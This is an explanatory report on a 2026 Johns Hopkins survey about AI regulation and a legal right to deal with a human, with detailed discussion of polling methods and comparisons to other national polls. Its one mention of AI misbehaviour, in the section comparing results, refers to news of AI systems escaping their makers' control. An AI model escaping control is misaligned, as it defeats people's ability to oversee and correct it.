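# The 2026 Johns Hopkins survey on AI regulation and the right to a human

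## How the survey was done and how to read a poll

In June 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a national survey of how Americans use artificial intelligence (AI), how they feel about it and which laws they want for it. The press paid the most attention to the result on a right to a human, a legal entitlement to deal with a person instead of an AI system in settings such as hospitals, courts, schools or benefits offices. More than seven in ten respondents wanted this right, and a similar share wanted a disclosure rule requiring companies and public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI is judging them.

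The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law at the time, so people on every side of the debate over passing one have reason to cite results like these. How much readers can trust the results depends on how the researchers found respondents, exactly what they asked, and how well about two thousand people represent more than 260 million adults.

### Who ran it

Christopher Honey, a computational cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, and Rolando Masís-Obando, a computational neuroscientist, wrote the survey with colleagues. The university funded it through a Johns Hopkins Nexus Award. The polling company SurveyUSA ran the survey from April 29 to May 4, 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Want More AI Regulations*. SurveyUSA recruited 2,122 people online, who filled in the questionnaire themselves, in English, in a browser or a phone app. The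 university released the results on June 15.

The researchers made the survey for "The Future of Our Realities", a free one-day conference on what AI is doing to work and to truth. The psychology departments of Johns Hopkins and Princeton hosted it in Washington on June 20. The invitation, which UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) passed on to its staff and students, lists psychologists, an economist, a historian and several technology founders among the speakers. Masís-Obando told reporters that the team wants to repeat the survey every year to see how opinions change, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026).

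Neither news account prints the survey questions, explains how SurveyUSA weighted the answers, or names the panel or website that supplied the respondents. The coverage identifies the source of the sample only as "online".

### Probability samples and opt-in samples

Recruiting respondents online can make it harder to know how well they represent the population. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, and so knows each person's chance of selection. Random selection limits how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys. The pollster adjusts it afterwards to resemble the population, but nobody knows what chance any given adult had of being in it.

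AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organization NORC runs at the University of Chicago, is an example of a probability sample. NORC draws households from a list that covers about 97% of US households, each with a known chance of being picked, asks them to join, and then sends the members surveys over a long period. This procedure is slow and expensive. The AP-NORC Center, which NORC runs jointly with the Associated Press, polls the panel regularly and describes the procedure in its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026).

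Volunteers are cheaper. They come from advertisements on social media, from sites that pay people for answering surveys, and from panels that anyone can join. Pollsters who use them try to build the right mix by other means. The Rutgers University researchers behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, for example, set quotas for different groups while recruiting and then reweighted the answers to match the population. Everything public about the Johns Hopkins survey points to an opt-in sample too. (The one way it might not be is if SurveyUSA had bought access to a randomly recruited panel, and it would be odd for the coverage to describe that as recruiting online.)

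The Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* tested three probability panels and three opt-in samples of volunteers. Pew compared each sample's results with good government figures on 28 facts about American adults, on subjects such as health, work, family life and voting. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Even the best opt-in sample, off by 5.0 points, was clearly less accurate than the worst probability panel, off by 3.0.

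The errors varied widely by subject. The opt-in samples came within two points of the official figures on how people had voted in 2020, which may be why such samples can do respectably in election polling. But they overstated the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points and the share receiving Social Security by 15, and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. These errors could matter for a survey that asks about benefits offices, because people who deal with such offices may care more than others about reaching a human there. If SurveyUSA's respondents resembled Pew's volunteers, it interviewed too many of these people.

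No government agency counts how many Americans want a right to a human, so the Johns Hopkins figures can't be checked directly. If a 73% result were off by six points, or even twelve, it would still be a majority. But an error of that size could easily account for the difference between 73% in one setting and 79% in another.

### Weighting and its price

Weighting means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample. The pollster gives each of them a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of about 0.89, so that adults under 30 count for 20% of the weighted sample.

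Real weights vary much more than that. CBS News/YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults about AI from May 13 to 15, shortly after SurveyUSA had finished, and used weights from 0.1 to 5.0, so some respondents counted fifty times as much as others. CBS News says the weights were based on gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

SurveyUSA's *Statement of Methodology*, which covers its polls in general, describes "minimal" weighting, where appropriate, to population targets for gender, age and race, but not education or past vote. If the company followed its usual practice for Johns Hopkins, it would not have corrected for having too many college graduates in the sample, and graduates may well differ from other people in how they use AI. But it may have used more elaborate weighting for a university client.

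Even careful weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. If two women have the same age, race and education, a weighting scheme based on those traits treats them as interchangeable, even if one spends much of the day online and answers surveys for gift cards and the other does neither. This does little harm on many subjects, but it is more of a worry in a survey about AI, because comfort with being online is so closely related to the survey's subject.

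Weighting also costs precision. When a few people count for a lot, the result depends heavily on who those few happen to be. The design effect expresses this cost: it is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance of an estimate. A common approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, needs only the weights themselves:

design effect ≈ 1 + (standard deviation of the weights ÷ their mean)²

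In the under-30s example, the mean weight is 1 and the variance is about 0.11, so the design effect is about 1.11. Polls with more uneven weights commonly have design effects between 1.5 and 2.

### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for chance in who was sampled, usually at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method: if a pollster repeated the same survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true population figure. The formula is

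margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) × √(design effect)

where p is the share giving an answer, as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The middle term is the standard error, the typical size of a chance miss in a simple random sample. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the center.

The Johns Hopkins survey had a sample size (n) of 2,122. Pollsters normally quote the margin of error at p = 0.5, where it is widest. At that value, √(0.25/2,122) is 0.01085, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0213, or about ±2.1 points. That would be the margin for a simple random sample with no weighting.

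A more realistic margin of error requires a design effect. SurveyUSA's is not public, so this estimate borrows the 1.67 that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reported for its survey on AI in June and July 2026. Multiplying the Johns Hopkins margin by the square root of 1.67, about 1.29, widens it to about ±2.7 points. With that design effect, the 2,122 weighted respondents would provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 1,270 people. For answers near 75%, where many of the survey's main results lie, the same calculation gives a margin of about ±2.4 points.

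Other polls suggest that 1.67 is a reasonable guess. The AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults in September, almost the same number as SurveyUSA, and published a margin of ±2.9. UMass Lowell's *National Survey of U.S. Adults* (2026), which used a YouGov sample of 1,000, gives ±4.05. An exception is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives ±2.2 for 2,000 people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, carries that poll on its website. The table shows the design effect that each published margin implies.

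| Poll | Respondents | Margin with no design effect | Published margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC Center | 2,140 | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | about 1.9 |
| CBS News | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | about 1.6 |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.48 | 1.67 |
| UMass Lowell | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.05 | about 1.7 |

Bryson Gillette's poll is almost certainly no more precise than AP-NORC's larger one, even though its published margin of error is smaller. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but it quoted the margin for a simple random sample, which leaves out the effect of weighting. Anyone comparing AI polls should check for this before drawing conclusions from a small margin.

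Results for subgroups are much less certain than results for the whole sample. A group of 300 respondents has a margin of error of about ±5.7 points before any design effect, and about ±7.3 with a design effect of 1.67. In the AP-NORC Center poll, the margin was ±4.7 for the 669 Republicans and ±6.6 for the 405 independents. Gaps between groups are even less certain, because both figures can be off. The margin for a gap between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. With 300 people in each group, that is √(5.7² + 5.7²), or about 8 points, again before any design effect, so a seven-point gap could be due to chance alone.

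The researchers plan to repeat the survey every year. With a margin of ±2.7 points each time, the overall figure would have to move by nearly 4 points from one year to the next before chance stopped being a good explanation. If the researchers keep the wording and recruiting the same, comparing years should cancel out some of the sample's built-in lean, because that part should be similar each year.

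### What the margin leaves out

This arithmetic assumes random selection. With volunteers, the formula gives a sensible number only if they answer as non-volunteers with the same traits used in weighting would have. SurveyUSA acknowledges this difference, and since 2017 it has reported a "credibility interval" instead of a margin of sampling error. It also warns that errors from question wording, refusals and people it cannot reach "cannot be quantified".

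Pew's benchmarks give a rough sense of scale, though. If chance were the only source of error, a survey with a margin of ±2.7 points would miss by a little over 1 point on average, but Pew's opt-in samples missed by 5.8. Most of the error in an opt-in survey with that margin is probably not due to chance, and interviewing more volunteers of the same kind would not remove it.

Even a randomly selected sample can be unrepresentative, because people can decline to take part. In a 2024 report on one of its AmeriSpeak surveys, NORC put the panel's household recruitment rate at 22.3% and its retention rate at 78.8%. Together, those rates leave fewer than 18 of every 100 households, before anyone skips a particular questionnaire. Those who stay differ somewhat from the public. All three probability panels in the Pew Research Center comparison overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 percentage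 points, most likely because voters are more willing to take surveys.

SurveyUSA's method excluded people who do not go online and people who do not read English comfortably. Both groups might have particular trouble with an automated system at a clinic or a benefits office. If so, the survey's estimate of support for a right to a human would be too low, though this is a guess and the effect could be small.

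The lack of a published questionnaire matters most for question wording. News accounts describe what sounds like the same set of questions in several ways. The Independent writes in one place that people would appreciate having the option of a human representative, and in another that they want a legal right to one. The Daily Caller News Foundation describes laws that would let people opt out of AI, then reports the shares who "want to deal with humans" in each setting. A person could easily like having the option without wanting Congress to guarantee it, or want the guarantee and still use the chatbot most days. The best available guide to what respondents thought they were agreeing to is the researchers' own summary, quoted in The Independent, which refers to a "legal right to interact with another person, rather than an algorithm".

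## What the Johns Hopkins survey found

Support for a right to a human was highest in medical care (79% of respondents), followed by legal proceedings (76%), education (74%) and government (73%). The researchers also asked about other rules for AI, which tasks people would trust it with, how they feel about it and who they expect to gain from it. The university summarized the answers in a press release on EurekAlert, a news service for research institutions.

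### The rules people wanted

| Rule | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Right to a human in medical and mental health care | 79% |
| Right to a human when an AI "decides against you" | 79% |
| Right to a human in legal proceedings | 76% |
| Being told when one is interacting with AI | 75% |
| Right to a human in education and essential services | 74% |
| Right to a human in government | 73% |
| Ban on AI using people's faces and voices | 73% |
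| Labels on AI-generated images and video | 68% |

The mention of mental health care, essential services and decisions that go against a person comes from The Independent. The last is a different kind of right from the others. A patient with a right to a human in medical care could see a person from the start, whereas someone turned down by an AI would get a person only after the refusal. Someone could support one right without supporting the other, and providing a human only after a refusal would probably require far fewer staff.

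The Independent also wrote that more than 73% wanted the right "in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices", as though the same people had asked for all four. The percentages don't establish that. The lowest of the four is 73%, so at most 73% of respondents wanted a human in every setting. The share who did not back the right was 21% for medical care, 24% for legal proceedings, 26% for education and 27% for government. These add up to 98%, so if they were all different people, only 2% of the sample would have wanted a human in every setting. That is very unlikely, because someone who wants a human doctor will often want a human judge too. The true figure is probably much closer to 73% than to 2%, but calculating it would require the individual answers.

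The differences between settings are small, and chance could explain some of them. Since the same people answered about every setting, the margin of error for a gap depends on how many of them gave different answers for the two settings:

margin of error for the gap = 1.96 × √((D − g²)/n) × √(design effect)

Here D is the fraction of respondents who answered differently for the two settings, g is the gap as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The gap between medical care and government is 6 points, and the two percentages allow at most 48% of respondents to have answered differently. Even at 48%, the margin is about ±3.8 points, using the same borrowed design effect of 1.67 as before, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The 2-point gap between legal proceedings and education is much less certain, because it falls within the margin if more than about 13% of respondents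 answered differently for the two. An unrepresentative sample could still account for either gap.

About as many respondents wanted to be told when they are interacting with AI (75%) as wanted a human available. Fewer wanted labels on AI images and video (68%). Perhaps such labels seem less important than knowing whether one is talking to a person or an AI.

The ban on AI using faces and voices is hard to interpret. The Independent treats it as a ban on deepfakes, meaning AI impersonations of real people, and notes that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 already outlaws sexually explicit ones. The 73% who supported the ban apparently wanted something broader, but the news reports don't mention consent, so it is unclear how much broader. Taken literally, the ban would stop an actor from licensing a synthetic copy of their own voice, though few respondents probably had that in mind.

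Respondents who did not support a proposal did not necessarily oppose it. The 21% who did not back a right to a human in medical care, for example, could include people who were unsure or had never thought about it. The news reports give no separate figure for opposition.

### Trust in AI for different tasks

Respondents' trust in AI depended heavily on the task. They trusted it most to look up facts (67% trusted it) and least to decide a court case (81% did not).

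The answers on trust fit with the high support for a right to a human in settings where a mistake could do serious harm. A person can check or ignore a wrong fact from a chatbot, but a defendant can't ignore a verdict. The answers also show that at least a third of respondents trusted AI to look up facts without feeling positive about it, since only about a third felt positive about AI overall.

More people distrusted AI to decide a court case (81%) than wanted a right to a human in legal proceedings (76%). At least 5% of respondents therefore distrusted an AI judge but did not back the right. Some of them may have wanted to keep AI from judging cases at all, which a right to opt out would not do. Others may have seen no need for a new law against something they don't expect to happen. "Legal proceedings" also includes scheduling and paperwork, which a person could reasonably be happy to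 leave to a machine.

### How people feel about AI

Overall, about a third of respondents felt positive about AI, a third negative and a third mixed. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, 80% of skilled daily users felt optimistic about AI, compared with 24% of people who had tried it only a handful of times.

The 56-point gap is too large to plausibly be chance, but it doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. People who like a tool also use it more and get better at it, while those who dislike it after two or three tries tend to stop. A single survey can't separate the effect of use on opinion from the effect of opinion on use. Following the same people over several years could help, but surveying new people each year would not.

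The comparison is also between two extremes. "Skilled daily users" are people who use AI every day and count as good at it, presumably by their own account, so the group excludes someone who uses it daily because a manager insists but feels hopeless at it. Skilled daily users can't make up more than about 42% of the sample, because their positive answers alone would then put the overall positive share above a third.

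Almost half of working adults aged 18 to 29 said they felt pressure to use AI tools, compared with about 20% of those aged 60 and over. Many people over 60 have retired, so the older group is probably fairly small. If some people use AI every day because they feel they have to, it is less surprising that daily users also want rules for it.

In the survey, 41% of adults aged 18 to 29 had a positive outlook on AI, compared with 18% of those aged 60 and over. Differences in experience with AI probably account for some of this gap, but perhaps not all of it. The older group was less positive than even the people who had tried AI only a handful of times. This may be because many older people have never tried it, or because age itself makes a difference.

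Gallup (2026) seems to have found the reverse. In its survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025, and negative views were especially common among younger adults. Both results could be right if many older people have mixed feelings. If 41% of young adults are positive and 47% are negative, only 12% are in between. The news coverage of the Johns Hopkins survey gives only the positive share for each age group, which isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

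The two surveys also asked about different things. A student who likes using a chatbot for coursework but thinks AI is bad for the country could answer Johns Hopkins positively and Gallup negatively. So the 41% is weak evidence that young people think AI is good for society.

### Inequality and the digital dividend

The Independent reports that about 60% of adults expected AI to widen inequality over the next decade, and that respondents expected large technology companies to gain power. Only about a third were negative about AI overall, so more than a quarter of respondents must have expected it to widen inequality without feeling negative about it.

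The researchers also tested support for a "digital dividend", a tax on AI companies that would fund a small monthly payment to every American adult. Sixty percent of Democrats supported it, as did 52% of Republicans and 52% of independents.

The Independent calls this "broad support", which is fair in that all three groups were above half. But 52% is not a secure majority. If each group made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error for each would be about ±4.8 points, with the same design effect as before, so true support among Republicans or independents could easily be a little under half. The margin for a gap between two groups of that size would be about ±6.7 points. The 8-point difference between Democrats and Republicans is therefore probably real, but it only slightly exceeds that margin.

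The dividend would give people money at someone else's expense, yet it got clearly less support than a right to a human, so at least some respondents were telling the proposals apart. Respondents in opt-in surveys sometimes agree with whatever they are shown, and a list of proposals that all get around 75% can raise the suspicion that this has happened. The dividend result doesn't rule out a general tendency to agree, which could still have raised every figure by several points.

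### What "strongly support" could mean

In its release, the university used the words "strongly support" to describe opinion on the rules, but did not explain whether its percentages combine strong and mild support. The phrase could mean at least three things:

- The researchers offered "strongly support" and "somewhat support" as separate answers, and the percentages count only the first.
- They offered both answers and added them together, and "strongly" is the university's description of a large total.
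- They offered only a plain yes or no, in which case the percentages contain no information about how strongly anyone felt.

Combining strong and mild support into one figure makes a large difference. A YouGov poll, *AI poll results 20260402* (2026), reported them separately: 27% of respondents wanted somewhat more regulation of AI and about half wanted much more. Roughly a third of the people who wanted more regulation were therefore mild supporters. If the Johns Hopkins respondents divided in the same way and the 79% for medical care is a combined figure, only about half of all respondents strongly supported a right to a human in medical care.

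The first reading, that 79% chose "strongly support" alone, is the least likely. Adding mild supporters would probably have brought total support to around 90% or more, which is rare for questions about new laws. The percentages make more sense as total support, and they should not be quoted as shares of people who feel strongly.

The Daily Caller News Foundation went further, reporting that "most Americans overwhelmingly support" more regulation. "Overwhelmingly" normally describes the size of a majority, but here it describes how strongly each person in the majority feels, and nothing in the article supports that claim.

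In *The Future of Work and Truth* (2026), Future Realities describes itself as a think tank and conference for "the junction of technology and humanity". It presented the June conference for which the researchers made the survey, and its website hosts the full results, where readers can look for a split between strong and mild support. The conference invitation refers to preserving "human agency" and "trustworthy institutions". Organizers with those concerns have a reason to ask about a right to a human, and perhaps to describe support for it warmly, but this is not evidence that they slanted the questions.

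### Do daily users want regulation too?

Honey said that "daily users of AI, and people who view AI positively, also want regulation", and that this had surprised the team. It would mean that the demand for rules does not come only from people who dislike AI or never use it. But the university gave no figure for daily users, so "want regulation" could mean that 51% of them want it or that 80% do. Honey also did not specify which regulation they want, and a daily user might want labels on AI images but not a right to a human.

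The overall results imply that more than a third of respondents with positive feelings about AI wanted a right to a human in medical care. The survey found that 79% of all respondents wanted this right, while about 67% had negative or mixed feelings about AI. Even if everyone with negative or mixed feelings wanted the right, the other 12 points would have to come from people with positive feelings.

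This is only the minimum, and the real share is probably much higher. Support among the positive third could be as low as 50% only if about 93% of everyone else wanted the right. That would be surprising, so most people who view AI positively probably did want a right to a human in medical care. The case is weaker for government, where overall support was 73%. Support of 50% among people with positive feelings would require only about 85% among the rest, which is easier to believe.

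The same method reveals little about daily users because the coverage doesn't give their share of the sample. If they made up 30% of it and everyone else wanted the right in medical care, only 9 of the 79 percentage points would have to come from daily users, or 30% of that group. That combination is far-fetched, but it shows that the headline percentages can't replace the missing figure for daily users.

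Johns Hopkins said that support for a right to a human crossed party lines, but it did not publish figures for this claim. Such figures would be simple to publish. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, breaks down the answers to each question by party, AI use and age. The party figures in news reports on the Johns Hopkins survey are for the digital dividend, which is a different policy.

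### How a right to a human became a story about customer service

The university named medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices as the places where people wanted a right to a human. The Independent's headline began "Hate talking to AI customer support?", and its article opened with the frustration of dealing with automated customer service. *Hate AI support?* (Lee, 2026), published by the Florida radio station WDBO, had a similar headline and a photograph captioned as a comparison of AI and humans in customer service. Both articles list the settings the university named, but neither gives a result for customer service.

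The survey's closest figure on customer service is the 74% for "essential services". If respondents took that to include the electricity company or the bank, some may have been thinking of a phone line with a chatbot. But the phrase would not normally cover an airline or a clothing shop. The survey provides no good reason to apply its percentages to businesses like these, where a bad experience with a chatbot usually wastes a customer's time and money rather than harming their health or restricting their liberty.

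Most Americans may well also want a human when they call an airline, but they could still see a law requiring one as excessive, since a dissatisfied customer can often go to a competitor. A person dealing with a court or a benefits office usually has no such choice, which is one of the better arguments for a legal right to a human there.

The coverage also blurred the policy itself, partly by treating a legal right as an option. Lee's radio report also says respondents want "legal restrictions on AI" in government, education and health care, which could be much stronger than a right to a human. A hospital could comply with a right to a human and still use AI for every patient who didn't object, but a restriction might stop it from using AI even for patients who preferred it. The Independent had already used the phrase "legal restrictions" for the 73% result on government. Lee's report covers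 much the same points in much the same order, and its most exact figure is "over 70 percent", so it was probably a summary of existing coverage and is not separate confirmation of the results.

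## What other national surveys found in 2026

Nearly all polls on AI regulation in 2026 found that a majority of Americans wanted more of it, but the level of support varied widely. It ranged from 45% of registered voters who said in a June poll that there was too little regulation to 91% of adults who said in a September poll that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Quoting only one of these polls could make the public look either divided or almost unanimous.

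Most of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions, though some may come from who was polled. The Johns Hopkins survey almost certainly used volunteers, so polls that selected people at random are the better check on its results.

### Polls that selected people at random

Of these polls, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's had the most direct question about regulation. Its sample was 1,320 adult citizens from a probability panel, interviewed between June 16 and July 19, about six weeks after the Johns Hopkins survey. Sixty-eight percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. When the center asked the same question in February and March, 65% answered "too little". The research company SSRS conducted that earlier wave mostly online, with a few phone interviews, according to the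 center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

The Pew Research Center polls a panel that it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Its 2026 surveys asked about the speed of AI, people's feelings toward it, and their confidence in the government to regulate it, but not about how much regulation they want. In *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which covered 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, 19% chose "at about the right pace" and 16% were not sure. In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which covered 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

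The AP-NORC Center also asked about the speed of AI development in its poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Respondents also rated several possible goals for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and a similar share said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half gave promoting innovation the same rating.

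The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reported the highest totals. In this national poll, 74% of adults said it was very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI systems, and another 17% said it was somewhat important. Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", was favored by 86% and opposed by 9%. Quinnipiac has long had interviewers call random phone numbers. The September results include an answer that some people volunteered, which is consistent with interviewers having asked the questions aloud.

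### Polls of volunteers, and polls with less clear methods

Rutgers used the largest of the opt-in samples, 5,154 adults whom the market research company PureSpectrum surveyed online from July 5 to August 1. Given a choice, 59% said AI needed strict regulation because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The researchers weighted the answers by internet use as well as the usual traits. This should ease, but can't remove, the worry that people who volunteer for online surveys are unusually comfortable online.

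In a Navigator Research poll conducted from October 1 to 5, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Navigator is a polling project for the political left, led by the polling firms Global Strategy Group and GBAO, with an advisory committee drawn largely from progressive groups and unions. It normally interviews about 1,000 registered voters at a time (Navigator Research, *Navigator Update 05.07.2026*, 2026). For its December 2025 poll, a company supplied volunteers from an opt-in panel, and the pollsters checked them against a voter file (Russell, Smith and Cousens, *Views of AI and data centers*, 2025). This check confirms that respondents are registered voters, but it doesn't make them a random sample.

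The CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May used YouGov's panel, which also consists of volunteers. Respondents said what they expected the government to do about AI, not what they wanted it to do. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS poll in September found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

Vanderbilt University polled 1,032 adults from February 20 to 23, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI. The article doesn't give an overall figure or the sampling method, so this poll deserves a little less weight than Annenberg's.

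Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people from June 1 to 4 for the news service The Center Square. Columbia Gorge News reports that 45% of registered voters in the survey said there was too little government regulation of AI, 23% said there was about the right amount and 13% said there was too much.

### Why the totals run from 45% to 91%

| Poll | Answer in favor of regulation | Share | Opposite answer | Share |
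|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noble Predictive Insights | There is too little regulation | 45% | There is too much | 13% |
| Rutgers | Strict regulation, because of risks | 59% | Minimal regulation, to promote innovation | 25% |
| Navigator Research | More regulation | 66% | Less regulation | 12% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 68% | Government has done too much | 8% |
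| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require independent safety standards | 86% | Oppose requiring them | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Guardrails are important | 91% | Guardrails are not important | 7% |

Annenberg's 68% and Quinnipiac's 91% could reflect the same public opinion, because someone who thinks the government has already done about the right amount probably also thinks guardrails are important. Annenberg's 68% plus the 22% who chose "about the right amount" makes 90%, almost exactly Quinnipiac's figure. The opposing answers also nearly match, at 8% and 7%. The match may be partly luck, since the polls were two or three months apart, but it suggests that the 91% includes a fair number of people who are content with the current rules.

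Quinnipiac's guardrails figure also combines two answers, and counting only "very important" lowers it to 74%. People can easily agree to "guardrails" because the word suggests safety without committing them to a particular law.

Rutgers asked how much regulation there should be, whereas Annenberg asked whether there should be more or less than now. Someone who thinks AI has almost no rules, and would like a few, could truthfully tell Annenberg that the government has done too little without wanting "strict" regulation. Sixteen percent of the Rutgers respondents chose neither strict nor minimal regulation, and some of them probably held this view.

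The Rutgers question also gave a reason for each side. This probably helps explain why 25% chose minimal regulation when only 8% told Annenberg that the government had done too much. Some people who have no complaint about the current amount of regulation will still choose less when they hear that less regulation promotes innovation. In Navigator's December poll, the option for more regulation also included a reason, to limit AI's "potential negative impact on society", which could have added a few points to its support.

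The Noble and Annenberg questions are very similar, which makes the 23-point difference between their results harder to explain. One cause is that about 19% of people in Noble's poll chose none of its three answers, while only 1% in Annenberg's were unsure or gave no answer. Among people who did choose an answer, 56% in Noble's poll and 69% in Annenberg's said "too little," so the difference in non-answers accounts for 9 or 10 of the 23 points. The rest could come from polling registered voters instead of all adult citizens, from differences in recruiting, or from the questions asked just before. Annenberg's figure is preferable on sampling grounds.

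Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is the only one in the table that includes a possible downside of regulation ("even if it slows down AI development"), and support was still 86%. However, most Americans may not see slower development as a downside. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. The first group could see a slowdown as a reason to support the standards.

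Differently worded questions produced totals in between. Fox News found in May that 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The question didn't specify how, so a voter who wanted Congress to stop the states from passing AI laws could also have called it urgent. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

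### How the Johns Hopkins results compare

In the Johns Hopkins survey, support for the rules ranged from 68% to 79%, above most of the totals for regulation in general and below Quinnipiac's. This is roughly what one would expect, because the researchers apparently described a specific protection and asked whether people wanted it, without offering an alternative.

Support for disclosure rules was similar in the two surveys, even though the Rutgers questions were about being judged by AI and the Johns Hopkins question was about interacting with it. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, 76% said companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and 77% said schools should disclose when they use AI to evaluate students. In the Johns Hopkins survey, 75% wanted people to be told when they are interacting with AI.

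Rutgers also reported how many people opposed disclosure rules, which the coverage of the Johns Hopkins survey did not. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of the three rules, so at least 17% must have taken neither side on each. If opinion in the Johns Hopkins sample was similar, most of the 25% who did not back disclosure had no firm view, and few opposed it.

The agreement between these surveys is weaker evidence of the quality of the samples, because Rutgers also used volunteers. If people who volunteer for online surveys are unusually supportive of disclosure rules, both figures would be too high by a similar amount and would still match.

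The nearest evidence on the right to a human also comes from Rutgers, whose researchers asked about AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision in any of these without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% did not want AI involved at all. Some would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. These answers fit well with the Johns Hopkins survey, in which 79% wanted a right to a human when an AI "decides against you".

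Most Rutgers respondents wanted a person involved from the start, whether or not the applicant asked. That is a different policy from a right to a human, under which a bank could let AI decide every loan and provide a person only to applicants who asked for one. Someone who holds the Rutgers respondents' view could see little use for such a right, since it would put the burden of asking on the applicant.

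AP-NORC's result on "human control" is weak evidence of support for a right to a human, although it comes from a better sample. By September, there was a lot of news about AI systems escaping their makers' control. A respondent with that danger in mind could rate human control as extremely important without objecting to a chatbot at the benefits office.

### Doubts about the government

Many people who want more regulation doubt the government can provide it. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively, and only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit. In a CBS News (2026) survey, 67% said federal policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate uses of AI.

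People don't have much more faith in the companies. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and the Quinnipiac poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

This distrust makes Annenberg's 68% somewhat harder to interpret. Most people who say the government has done too little presumably want it to do more, but someone could criticize its record and still expect new rules to be useless or badly written.

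Most respondents to Annenberg's spring survey wanted government to take the lead in regulating AI, with 52% choosing the federal government and 15% the states. A third were unsure. Navigator Research let people pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48%, while a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33% and AI companies got 21%. The popularity of independent experts may partly explain why the proposal for "independent" safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll did so well.

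### Differences between the parties

| Poll and answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
| AP-NORC Center: AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research: more regulation | 74% | 61% |
| Rutgers: strict regulation | 62% | 57% |
| Vanderbilt University: favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% |

In every poll, majorities of both parties gave the answer shown in the table. Annenberg's 58% for Republicans comes from 515 interviews in the summer. Its margin of error is about ±5.5 points including the design effect, so the true figure is unlikely to be below half. AP-NORC's 54% for Republicans is less secure, because its margin of ±4.7 points extends below half.

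The gap between the parties ranged from 5 to 22 points. Republicans were the more favorable group in Vanderbilt's poll, but chance could explain that result. If Vanderbilt interviewed about 400 people from each party, the margin of error for the gap would be about ±7 points even before accounting for weighting.

The gap in Annenberg's survey may be so large partly because Annenberg asked people to judge the government. Donald Trump was president throughout 2026, which gave Democrats a reason to say the government had done too little. The CBS poll offers some support for this explanation, since 80% of Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, compared with 47% of Republicans. But the explanation is incomplete, because AP-NORC found an equally large gap when it asked about the speed of AI development without mentioning the government.

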